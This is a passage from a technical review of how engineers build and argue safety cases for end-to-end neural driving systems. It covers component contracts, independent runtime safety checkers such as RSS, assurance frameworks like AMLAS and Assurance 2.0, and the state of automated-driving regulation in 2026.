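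In some designs, perception and planning depend on each other while the car drives. In *Perception in Plan* (2025), the network plans in steps and, at each step, directs perception to the regions around candidate paths. This may use computing power well, but it makes the contracts circular. Perception can be guaranteed to detect a pedestrian only if the planner considers a path near that person, and the planner can be guaranteed to avoid the person only if perception detects them. If no early candidate path passes near the pedestrian, the system could satisfy both contracts and still later turn the car towards someone it never detected.

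Păsăreanu and colleagues explained in 2018 that rules for reasoning with circular contracts can be sound if the proof uses induction over time. Engineers show that both promises hold at the first step, and that if they have held at every step so far, they hold at the next. To do this for a network, engineers would again need to state the promises in terms of named quantities.

### Contracts that find faults

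A contract can be useful even if nobody can prove that the component meets it. Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2024), in *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, wrote contracts for InterFuser, a driving model that outputs boxes around other vehicles. They used a model checker to prove that the contracts together rule out a crash with a vehicle in front. Then they ran InterFuser through 288 highway simulations in CARLA, compared its boxes with the simulator's true positions, and recorded which contracts it broke. It crashed in 62 runs.

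| Part | What its contract requires | Runs that broke it | Crashes preceded by a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Distances within 2 m, correct lane | 169 | 58 |
| Control | Brake when the reported distance is too short | 127 | 52 |
| Planner, within control | Recognise a danger that the boxes show | 123 | 50 |
| Braking decision, within control | Brake when the planner signals danger | 105 | 45 |

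The contracts locate the faults much more precisely than a crash report would. For instance, they show that the model sometimes computed a wrong safe distance even though it had correctly detected the vehicles ahead in its lane. In three crashes, neither perception nor control breached its contract, and the researchers traced these to a mistake in how their experiment counted crashes.

The contracts are less precise as warnings. Perception violated its contract in 169 runs, but only 58 of those violations came in the final dangerous moments before a crash. The contracts also show a limit that greater accuracy would not remove, because InterFuser detects nothing beyond 20 metres. At the braking of 4.6 m/s² that the researchers assume, a car travelling faster than about 49 km/h could not stop before reaching a stationary obstacle first detected at that distance, even if it reacts instantly.

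This method finds faults in simulated runs but doesn't prove that other runs are safe. It also depends on InterFuser's readable boxes. For a monolithic network, engineers could monitor only the top-level requirement not to crash.

### Contracts with probabilities

Engineers can also guarantee that a property holds with a certain probability, rather than always. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simplified emergency braking system with three distance sensors. The radar has an accuracy guarantee that applies if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser has one that applies if there is no rain or snow. The camera, which uses machine learning, has no guarantee. The system takes the median of the three readings, so if the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is too, however wrong the camera is.

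This argument covered 35% of the simulated conditions without any testing, so the researchers could run all their simulations on the other 65%. After eight hours, they had shown that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% from testing the whole system. Their method gave a stronger guarantee in 15 minutes than whole-system testing did in eight hours.

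The saving came from the two sensors with guarantees, not from a proof about the neural network. The sensors were simple models that added errors to the true distance. A lower bound of 94.59% still allows failure in about one case in 18, and combining many contracts weakens such bounds further. If two parts meet their contracts with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, both do so with a probability of at least $p_1 + p_2 - 1$. For ten parts at 99% each, the guaranteed probability that all meet their contracts is only 90%.

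Proving the conventional parts is starting to take less work. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the braking proofs by hand, but Claude Code wrote the proofs for a comparable drone system in a few minutes, and the proof checker Lean checked both sets. Perception is still the hard part, because it gives a proof assistant no requirement to work from.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured how often perception fails and used those rates to calculate the probability that the whole system fails. They returned to TaxiNet and analysed bright and dark conditions separately. The network estimated the plane's heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. For a plane that very probably starts on the centreline and points along it, the worst-case probability of straying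 too far within 40 steps was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. Pooling the images gave 0.307, which is too high for bright conditions and too low for dark ones.

They also derived a rule for longer journeys. If each stretch fails with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, and the plane ends each stretch in a state that is good enough to start the next, then $k$ stretches fail with a probability of at most

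$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k$$

The rule works for any order of conditions, so nobody has to predict when the light will change. But the bound grows quickly. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it reaches 63% after 100 stretches. With $\varepsilon = 0.306$, the value used for any mixture of bright and dark, it reaches 84% after five.

The calculation also treats each estimate as an independent random draw that depends only on the plane's state and the lighting. A real network may repeat the same mistake as long as a shadow lies across the taxiway, and a controller recovers less easily from a run of identical errors than from scattered ones. Engineers could add the shadow as another condition if they know about it and have images of it.

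### Can joint training keep a readable interface?

If contracts need named quantities, developers could build those quantities into an end-to-end network. Huang and colleagues moved towards this with a planner that learns from the lane centrelines its own perception detects. Their training encourages the planner to agree with perception on average, but it doesn't ensure agreement in every scene. The perception outputs they build on include latent features as well as readable lanes and paths.

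A stricter design would pass only readable quantities to the planner and still train everything together. Engineers could then write all three lines of the braking proof again. However, as in a modular system, the planner would not receive information that the interface has no field for, such as the feet visible under the van.

Joint training could also break the contract. Suppose the car brakes too late near parked vans. Training might correct this by changing the planner, or by making perception output distances that are 3 metres too short near vans. Both changes reduce the error in the path, but the second breaks the 2-metre contract. Developers can give the perception error more weight in training, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. They can also freeze perception once it has passed its tests and train only the planner, but training would then no longer use errors in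 the path to improve perception, which was one of the main reasons for training the system end to end.

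## Can an independent safety check supply the missing guarantee?

Developers can leave an end-to-end network unchanged and add a checker that tests each path the network proposes against physics and traffic rules. If a path fails, a fallback takes over. Unlike a detector of unfamiliar conditions, the checker tests the path itself, so it can reject an unsafe one even when the camera image looks ordinary. An assurance case could then rest on the checker and the fallback, which may be simple enough to verify, rather than on the network.

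The idea of an independent safety check is older than today's driving networks. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces it to the Simplex architecture, in which a verified baseline controller takes over from a high-performance one when safety is threatened. In *SafetyNet*, Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) put a simple rule-based layer behind a planner trained by imitation, and the combined system drove a real car in downtown San Francisco. They report that the layer cut the planner's collisions by 95%.

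### One path through the checker

Suppose the car is passing parked vans at 40 km/h when a pedestrian steps into its lane 15 metres ahead, and the network's output is to continue at the same speed.

1. The checker tests whether the tyres and brakes can follow the path. Driving straight on at a constant speed passes.
2. It compares the path with where the pedestrian could be over the next few seconds. The car would reach the person after 1.35 seconds, so the path fails.
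3. The car turns to its fallbacks. In the chain that *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes, the first is to continue the last planned path, which here also hits the person. The next is a fail-safe path, in this case braking within the lane. The car needs about 12 metres to stop from this speed, so this path passes.
4. If the fail-safe path had failed too, the car would make an emergency stop. Nothing verifies this last step, because the car has no other option left.

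The car stops with just under 3 metres to spare, so the check can take at most about a quarter of a second. If the pedestrian had appeared 8 metres away, the car would still have hit them at about 27 km/h, unless the checker had already slowed it down beside the vans.

### Three developers' designs

In August 2026, Waymo described an "independent onboard validation layer" that checks every path its driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that violates a limit or risks a collision. The layer itself uses AI, including reinforcement learning and reasoning techniques inspired by generative AI. This probably lets it judge situations that nobody could write down as rules, but also makes it hard to verify. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) leaves machine learning out of the guard in its worked example for that reason. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai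 told Axios that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". That is a reason to have a checker, but also a reason to doubt one built from AI.

NVIDIA runs a classical driving system and a reasoning system side by side. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, each produces a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and selects one in real time. NVIDIA describes the classical system as safety-certified and runs its Alpamayo model on the reasoning system. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also mentions "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo. Self Driving Cars 360, an industry site, describes NVIDIA's guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, that have their own perception.

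NVIDIA's design has the advantage that the fallback can keep driving instead of just stopping. But if one system brakes and the other drives on, the arbitration layer has to determine which is right. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the logic for switching between redundant systems can itself fail, and that research on safety algorithms tends to neglect this.

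Mobileye's scheme has three parts, called Primary, Guardian and Fallback. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* explains that the scheme fails only if at least two of them fail. For example, the Primary might plan an unsafe path and the Guardian might wrongly approve it. Mobileye has also published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules it thinks a safe path should satisfy.

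### The following-distance rule

Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* lists five rules: keep a safe distance from the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. The rules don't depend on how the car computes its path, so a developer could use them to check an end-to-end network.

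Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, turn the first rule into a formula for the smallest safe gap:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \,\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at $a$ during that time and then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ from the start. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

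Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with $\rho = 0.5$ s, $a = 2$ m/s², $b_{\min} = 6$ m/s² and $b_{\max} = 8$ m/s². Then

$$d_{\min} = 7.5 + 0.25 + 21.33 - 14.06 \approx 15.0 \text{ m}$$

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car must react within its response time and then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

The proof that this works is by induction. No collision can happen while the gap is safe. When the gap becomes unsafe, the definition of $d_{\min}$ ensures that it is still just large enough for the rear car to stop behind the front one. The rear car brakes until it stops or the gap is safe again, and the same argument then applies to the next dangerous moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states the rules for following and for head-on traffic as theorems about a formal model.

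The result depends on the chosen limits. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a gap of 15 metres is 2.8 metres too short, and the rear car could hit the front car at about 21 km/h. A higher value of $b_{\max}$ would prevent this but require larger gaps. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would need to be 29 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say normal traffic could not flow under that assumption. They want regulators to set the limits.

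### No collision, or no blame?

With the full set of rules, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim to guarantee that a car will never cause a collision. They don't try to prove the stronger claim that it will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop other cars from driving into it. They do prove that if all road users followed the rules, nobody would collide.

The difference matters for the pedestrian behind the van. Under RSS, a car may assume that hidden people won't move into its path faster than some reasonable speed. If someone runs out faster than that, the car may hit them without breaking a rule. Mobileye defends this kind of assumption by pointing out that a car prepared for a child on a fast electric bike would have to crawl past every row of parked vehicles, which no human driver does. That is a fair description of how people drive, but a proof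 that the car would not be to blame doesn't support an assurance case's claim that "the car does not hit a person who steps out from behind a parked vehicle".

The guarantee that the car won't cause a collision also holds only under certain conditions:

- Perception reports every relevant road user, with accurate enough positions and speeds.
- Other road users stay within the assumed limits on speed, braking and acceleration.
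- The car's own brakes and steering perform as assumed.
- Whenever the checker rejects a path, the car has a safe alternative.

The first condition brings back the problem the checker was supposed to avoid. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues list four kinds of perception error: missing an object, reporting one that isn't there, getting its position or speed wrong, and misreading its meaning, such as the colour of a traffic light. The proof about following distance assumes that none of these errors occurs. Mobileye therefore aims for zero failures in driving decisions but only a very low failure rate in perception.

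### When both parts miss the same object

Suppose a network makes 0.001 unsafe proposals an hour and the checker misses one in 1,000 of them. If these failures are independent, an unsafe path gets through once in a million hours. But suppose that 5% of the unsafe proposals are due to an object that neither component detected. The checker approves all of those, so the rate is

$$0.001 \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001) \approx 0.000051 \text{ per hour}$$

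or about once in 20,000 hours, which is 51 times as often. A fleet that drives 100,000 hours a week would let through five unsafe paths a week instead of one every ten weeks. Making the checker perfect in all other cases would reduce the rate by only 2%.

Shared failures matter even more when the components are reliable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for at most one death in a billion hours of driving. If a fatal error required two independent sensing systems to fail together, the pair could meet that target even if each failed once in about 32,000 hours. But if 5% of one system's failures also affected the other, they would fail together about 1,600 times as often as the target allows.

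Mobileye claims its two subsystems are independent because one uses only cameras and the other uses laser and radar, and it multiplies their probabilities of missing an object. Sensing through different physics makes independence more plausible, but a van can hide a pedestrian from both cameras and lasers. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) adds a difference in method by pairing AI perception with a simpler fallback that uses no AI.

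Waymo calls its validation layer separate, but its documents suggest that the layer shares information with the driving model. In December 2025, Waymo wrote that the component that generates paths also produces "signals for trajectory validation", and that the model's readable outputs, such as objects, make safety validation possible while the car drives. If the layer gets its list of objects from the model it is checking, it would miss any pedestrian the model left off that list. Waymo did not specify there whether the layer also processes raw sensor data.

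Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested checkers that depend on the planner's own outputs in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They first used a rule that compared each planned path with the planner's predictions for other road users. The rule was usually right when it found an overlap, but most cases had no overlap, and in those it couldn't tell risky plans from safe ones. Their monitor, RiskMonitor, is a small network that combines the same predictions with the planner's latent features. It detected risk better than the rule, so the features contain information about danger that the predictions omit. But RiskMonitor still can't warn of a pedestrian who isn't represented in either the predictions or the features.

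### What do checks do to real planners?

RiskMonitor can prevent many collisions even though it isn't independent. Xiong and colleagues tested it in closed-loop simulations of dangerous situations, making the car brake to a stop whenever the estimated risk was high. UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%.

The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on how common danger is. About half of the cases in that simulator led to a collision. With the monitor set to catch half of the collisions, 95% of its alarms were correct. On ordinary nuScenes drives, at the same setting, only 47% to 63% were correct, depending on the planner.

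*AutoAgent0* (2026) provides the most detailed measurements of how much a safety check reduces a vehicle's progress. The researchers added components one at a time to SparseDriveV2, an end-to-end planner, on the Fail2Drive routes in CARLA. The last column counts how often the system rejected the planner's paths and triggered a fallback or recovery.

| System | Routes completed successfully (%) | Collisions per route | Triggers per km |
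|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4 | 0.445 | None |
| Plus a rule-based check | 60.0 | 0.095 | Not reported |
| Plus better perception for the check | 74.0 | 0.050 | 54.2 |
| Plus recovery planning | 83.4 | 0.145 | 20.3 |
| All of these, with the simulator's true scene | 90.3 | 0.110 | 26.2 |

The check alone prevented 79% of collisions, but the car completed slightly fewer routes because its only alternative to a rejected path was often a cautious fallback. Better perception improved both collision prevention and route completion. Some of the gain probably comes from additional sensing, because SparseDriveV2 uses only cameras, while the improved check also uses a laser sensor and extra detectors trained for pedestrians and obstacles. Even with better perception, the system intervened about once every 18 metres, which a passenger would hardly accept, although these routes are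 deliberately difficult.

Recovery planning uses a vision-language model to choose manoeuvres, such as reversing or passing an obstacle, which must then pass the safety check. It helped the car finish more routes but nearly tripled collisions, from 0.050 to 0.145 per route, because moving past an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it. Choosing a manoeuvre also takes seconds, and a car at 40 km/h travels 11 metres per second, so the method is better suited to a car that is already stuck than to one with a pedestrian in front of it.

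The researchers also tried simpler checks on 160 of the routes, with one run each. A version of RSS that braked whenever the gap was too small lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%, a difference of 13 routes, though the driving score rose from 66.7 to 69.5. Braking whenever the planner seemed uncertain lowered the success rate to 46.3%. The researchers built these versions themselves, so the results don't measure Mobileye's own system.

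The gains were smaller for BridgeDrive, the planner from which the check takes its basic detector. Adding the complete system reduced BridgeDrive's failed routes by only 35%, compared with about 55% for SparseDriveV2 and UniAD. Shared perception errors could explain the difference, but BridgeDrive also failed less often to begin with, and its remaining failures may be harder to prevent.

Other tests show the same trade-off. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) reports on 100 simulated junction cases in which a conventional controller had 4, 12 and 15 collisions when three, four and five vehicles were present, respectively. A filter prevented all of these collisions but also intervened in some cases where none would have occurred. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the safety layer made fewer emergency stops when it could use lane information from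 the learned part of the system, because it could then identify some obstacles as outside the car's lane. However, sharing this information can make the safety layer less independent of the learned part unless the designers restrict what the layer may use.

### Is stopping safe?

Most fallbacks stop the car in what engineers call a minimal risk condition. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) questions the assumption that less motion means less risk. Stopping on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway can be more dangerous than driving on. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* adds that the car has to remain safe throughout the manoeuvre and compute a suitable path while driving, possibly with a fault that limits what it can do.

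Braking for no reason is also dangerous. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) examines remotely driven cars that brake suddenly when they lose their connection, and finds that the chance of being hit from behind is not negligible. A checker can create the same risk by rejecting safe paths. If it checks ten paths a second and wrongly rejects one in 100,000, it makes a false intervention about every 2.8 hours. With one unsafe proposal per 1,000 hours, it would make about 360 false interventions for every justified one. If one in 1,000 false interventions led to a rear-end collision, the checker would cause a crash about every 2,800 hours, which would offset a good part of its benefit.

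Steering away from a collision has its own risks. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) compares several ways of correcting a learned planner when its planned left turn would put the car in the path of an oncoming one. One produced a path that no car could physically follow, and another avoided the collision by swerving into the oncoming lane. With the paper's own method, the car waited for the other car to pass and then turned.

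### Is checking easier than driving?

One objection to independent safety checks is that a checker able to reject every unsafe path would have to locate all road users, predict what they might do next and determine which rules apply. A component that could do all this could almost drive the car itself, and would be just as hard to assure.

The usual argument for an independent check is that checking an answer is easier than finding one, and the numbers for planning support this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a planner with 100 possible combinations of steering and acceleration at each step, which gives ten billion sequences over five steps. Checking one path under RSS is far simpler, because the car can calculate a limit for each road user separately and then obey the strictest. With 20 road users nearby, that takes 20 short calculations.

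*Certified Control* (2021) extends this reply to perception. The driving system has to submit a certificate for each proposed action, containing evidence that the action is safe, and a small trusted monitor checks it. For example, the certificate might contain authenticated laser readings showing that the lane is clear for the next 40 metres. The monitor only has to confirm that the readings are genuine, cover the lane closely enough and show no obstacle, so it doesn't have to identify anything. If the network overlooks a stopped lorry, it can't produce valid evidence that the lane is empty.

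This works well for solid objects in the car's path, but not for dangers that depend on what something means. Laser readings can show that the road beside a school bus is empty, but not that the car must wait there, that a child is about to cross, or that an empty lane is closed. The seven Waymo cars that entered construction lanes in May 2026 did so five months after the company described its validation layer. If the layer was running in those cars, it approved the paths. To reject them, the checker would have had to recognise a construction zone, probably with a learned model whose reliability the developer would also have to demonstrate.

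## What evidence do standards and regulators accept?

A developer usually has to convince an assessor or an approval authority that a driving network, or its checker, is reliable. Assessors work largely from published standards, most of which assume a system made of components. A single requirement, that the car must yield to pedestrians who are crossing or about to cross, is enough to test how well these standards fit an end-to-end network.

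### What the main standards cover

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic equipment. For a hazard such as a failure to yield, engineers rate how severe the harm would be, how often the car meets situations where it could occur, and whether anyone could still prevent it. They then set a safety goal and allocate it to components such as the camera, the pedestrian detector, the planner and the brakes. Chen and colleagues describe the standard's development process as a V, with requirements and design on one side and the matching tests on the other.

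Much of this still applies to a car with an end-to-end network. Engineers can fit a second camera in case the first fails, or memory that corrects flipped bits. But the network can steer the car toward a pedestrian even when every chip works, and it has no separate part to which engineers could trace the requirement to yield.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because perception, decision-making or the specification isn't good enough. Engineers look for conditions that trigger these weaknesses, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, and then improve the system or restrict its use. In a modular car, they might find that the detector missed the pedestrian, improve the detector and check that it still meets its specification. With a monolithic network, they learn only that the car didn't yield in the dark. Retraining may fix this, but it can also change how the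 car behaves in other situations.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies specifically to AI components. It requires developers to identify the hazards of the AI's behaviour, define each component's boundary and interfaces, check the quality and coverage of its data, and monitor it in use. Coverage is fairly well defined for a pedestrian detector, because engineers can count the labelled people by distance, posture and lighting. It is harder to measure for an end-to-end network, whose recordings contain the human driver's path but not the reason for slowing down. Engineers can run a separate detector over the recordings to count pedestrians, but it will undercount those who are hard to see. Defining the component's boundary is also of little help, because the component performs the whole driving task.

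UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, covers the complete assurance case for an autonomous product. Developers must argue that the product is safe, address a long list of topics or justify leaving them out, and submit the case to independent assessment. The standard doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark. An end-to-end network fits this format easily because the standard doesn't require separate perception and planning. This flexibility also means that an assessor can confirm that the case discusses pedestrians in wheelchairs without finding out whether the car yields to them.

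Chen and colleagues note that developers of end-to-end systems can hardly rely on standards alone because no validated standards for the technology exist yet. Even ISO/TS 5083, a newer specification meant to integrate the other standards for Level 3 and Level 4 driving, treats AI algorithms as software components.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

The standards leave open how to build the argument for a learned component. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides a procedure. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate it with a detector for stop signs:

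1. **Scoping.** Engineers take the safety requirements for the whole vehicle and allocate a share to the component. Because the car must obey stop signs, the detector must find any stop sign on the planned path within 80 metres in 95% of frames. It must report a sign that doesn't exist in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each real one within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into quantities they can measure on a model. Here, the detector needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines finding, classifying and locating objects. It has to reach this score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare and obstruction.
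3. **Data.** They specify data that are relevant to the operating environment, complete, accurate and balanced, and keep separate sets for development and verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the model and justify how they did it.
5. **Verification.** They test the model on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. **Deployment.** They check that the component still meets the vehicle's safety requirements once it is part of the vehicle.

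Each stage produces a part of the safety case, and a problem at one stage can send engineers back to an earlier one.

The translation in stage 2 is difficult, even for a detector. At 15 m/s and ten frames a second, a car spends about 53 frames within 80 metres of a sign. A detector that finds signs in 95% of all frames might miss each sign in two or three frames, which is harmless, or miss one sign in 20 completely. The original requirement applies to "any stop sign", so it rules out the second case, but a score averaged over a test set doesn't. A pedestrian detector with the same score might miss one person in 20 completely. Paterson and colleagues require developers to validate the translation through expert review or simulation.

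End-to-end networks cause problems from stage 1, the allocation of requirements to components. In a modular car, "yield to pedestrians" divides into finding the person in time, predicting that they will cross, and braking. An end-to-end car has one component, which receives the whole requirement. Stage 2 then needs a measurable definition of yielding that specifies to whom, how early and with how much clearance, which is another instance of the semantic gap. Stage 5 needs closed-loop tests, because yielding takes a series of actions, and those tests are nearly the same as the whole-vehicle tests in stage 6.

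The AMLAS argument also explicitly assumes that the system safety process has correctly identified the component's requirements. This assumption covers three requirements for the stop-sign detector, but everything a good driver does for an end-to-end network. Developers of a multi-head network could allocate detection to the object head, but the planner doesn't have to act on that head's output.

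Paterson and colleagues focus on supervised learning before deployment, and on traditional networks such as image classifiers rather than generative models. An end-to-end network trained purely by imitation arguably falls within that scope. A vision-language-action (VLA) model, or a network also trained by reinforcement learning, does not fit it well.

### RAISE: a safety case for a car that takes instructions

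Yu and colleagues developed RAISE for VLAs and used it to produce the small safety case for SimLingo outlined near the start. They began with the hazard analysis that carmakers already use under ISO 26262. They listed five functions of SimLingo, such as processing camera information and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving situations, from intersections to reversing. For each situation, they considered what would happen if a function failed.

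This kind of analysis normally covers only hazards. Yu and colleagues added "safe events", the expected outcomes when the car follows a harmless instruction, because a car that refuses every instruction never reaches its destination. They used the results to build two reusable argument patterns with blanks to fill in, one for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts adequate ones.

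If a passenger says "drive on" while someone is on the crossing, the instruction comes under the rejection pattern, which leads to the claim that SimLingo refuses dangerous instructions at an intersection. Once the crossing is clear, the same instruction is safe and comes under the acceptance pattern. The network therefore has to detect the pedestrian before it can classify the instruction. If the passenger says nothing and a person steps out, neither pattern applies, and the case falls under the much broader claim that SimLingo processes camera information properly. The patterns don't break that claim down further.

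In the last step of RAISE, the analyst searches the system's existing documentation for evidence to support each of the lowest-level claims. The evidence Yu and colleagues offer is thin. They report no new driving tests, and they justify the claim about accepting safe instructions partly by the need to avoid penalty points in the CARLA simulator. They leave ambiguous and hostile instructions, and conflicts between instructions and sensor data, for future work.

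A search for supporting documents can also miss contradicting evidence. In the Fail2Drive tests, SimLingo planned a path along a road printed on a wall, which counts against the claim about camera information. RAISE has no step for finding such results.

### Assurance 2.0: doubts as part of the argument

Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires that search. Developers write down each reason a claim might be false, called a defeater, and either answer it or openly accept it as remaining risk. The printed road would be a defeater for SimLingo's safety case.

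The framework also limits the steps in an argument to five kinds, which Chen and colleagues list. For the pedestrian, they might look like this:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim specific. "The car is safe around pedestrians" becomes "the car stops at least a metre short of anyone on a marked crossing".
- **Substitution** exchanges one claim for another that is equivalent or more useful, such as a claim about streets for one about a simulator.
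- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, for instance day, night and rain.
- **Calculation** combines numbers, such as the failure rates for those parts.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to test results.

Side claims justify these steps. The substitution is valid only if the simulator is realistic enough, and the decomposition only if day, night and rain cover the whole ODD. If an assessor objected that low sun is missing, the developer would have to add it to the decomposition or exclude it from the ODD.

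Bloomfield and Rushby aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. Engineers can resolve some doubts about an end-to-end network to that standard. For example, if an assessor suspects that the car brakes for pedestrians' shadows, engineers can test it without shadows. But if the assessor suspects that the network depends on a cue nobody has thought of, no list of tests can resolve the doubt, and the developer can only accept it as remaining risk. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Assurance 2.0 still has weaknesses in measuring confidence and managing such doubts.

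### What the law requires in December 2026

| Rules | Main evidence before driverless use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Audited safety management, a safety case, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads | Not yet in force |
| United States | The manufacturer's own certification | In force, with rules on driving performance in preparation |
| European Union | Tests in traffic scenarios, an audit and a review of documents | In force since 2022 |
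| United Kingdom | Government authorisation against a statutory safety standard | Act passed in 2024, full implementation planned for 2027 |
| China | A mandatory national standard with set test scenarios | Awaiting approval in June 2026 |

**United Nations.** In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two versions. Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because the official notice by the United Nations (2026) opened a six-month objection period on 30 July. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), however, reported that it would take effect in about a month. The other version, Global Technical Regulation 26, has no direct force. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*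 (2026) explains that each signatory is expected to start adopting it into national law, but can decline if it gives reasons.

The car must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass marks. A manufacturer therefore has to argue, for example, that its car yields to pedestrians well enough, and the authority has to judge the argument. The British delegation has since pointed out that some of the requirements have no provision for assessing them.

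Monitoring could give earlier warnings than crash counts. In papers from October 2026 that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the European Commission tested possible indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yielding would need a different indicator, such as how close the car comes to pedestrians. The Commission also proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, which is sensible when every car runs the same network.

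In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls. Most of these standards concern equipment. The standard for automatic emergency braking, which includes tests with pedestrian dummies, is the closest to a federal test of yielding. A company needs an exemption if its vehicle doesn't meet a standard, for example because it has no brake pedal. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency now attaches operating terms to such exemptions and can change those terms as the system develops. Companies must also report certain crashes. States have their own rules, and some don't permit commercial driverless services.

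In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for reporting and public disclosure. *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable, reports that the agency now plans a rulemaking on performance assessments for automated driving. The agency is also preparing voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases, with comments open until July 2027. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, has called for mandatory safety management systems (Holland & Knight, 2026), but Congress was still debating a federal framework in the summer.

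**European Union.** Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Its assessment "relies heavily on the traffic scenarios" relevant to each use. An authority can stage a scenario, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, and observe the car's response, whatever the car's internal design. The authority also audits the manufacturer's safety management, and the manufacturer reports on safety in service. For its supervised system, Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's general approval law, which covers new technology that existing rules don't fit. Under Article 39, the manufacturer must show that the technology provides at least the same level of safety as those rules.

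**United Kingdom.** Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. It judges them against safety principles that must aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. A company is legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the Act provides for investigation and sanctions afterwards. In 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

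Britain has also asked the UN group to consider approving a driving system separately from the vehicle. This would suit a company like Wayve, which supplies its network to carmakers, because one audit could cover several car models. The British paper lists the difficulties as splitting the requirements between the system and the vehicle, suppliers withholding information and unclear legal responsibility. Splitting the requirements raises the same allocation problem as AMLAS. For example, whether the car stops for a pedestrian depends on the network, where the carmaker mounts the cameras and how well the brakes work.

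China had finished drafting its mandatory standard by June 2026 and was putting it through approval, according to 王 (2026) in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*. The standard sets minimum safety levels for different degrees of automation and introduces standardised test scenarios. China's delegate told the UN working party that the national rules build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). This suggests that China will give standardised tests more weight than the UN rules do.

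None of these rules contains requirements specific to end-to-end learning. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, a co-author of Chen and colleagues' framework, praised the UN rules for being technology neutral. But in October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group examine end-to-end systems separately, because their decisions are hard to inspect, their behaviour is hard to reproduce and accident investigators may not find the root cause. The group has put the subject on the GlobalAutoRegs agenda for its meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December. Final drafts of any resulting amendments are due by January 2029.

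### Can a safety case accept a component that nobody understands?

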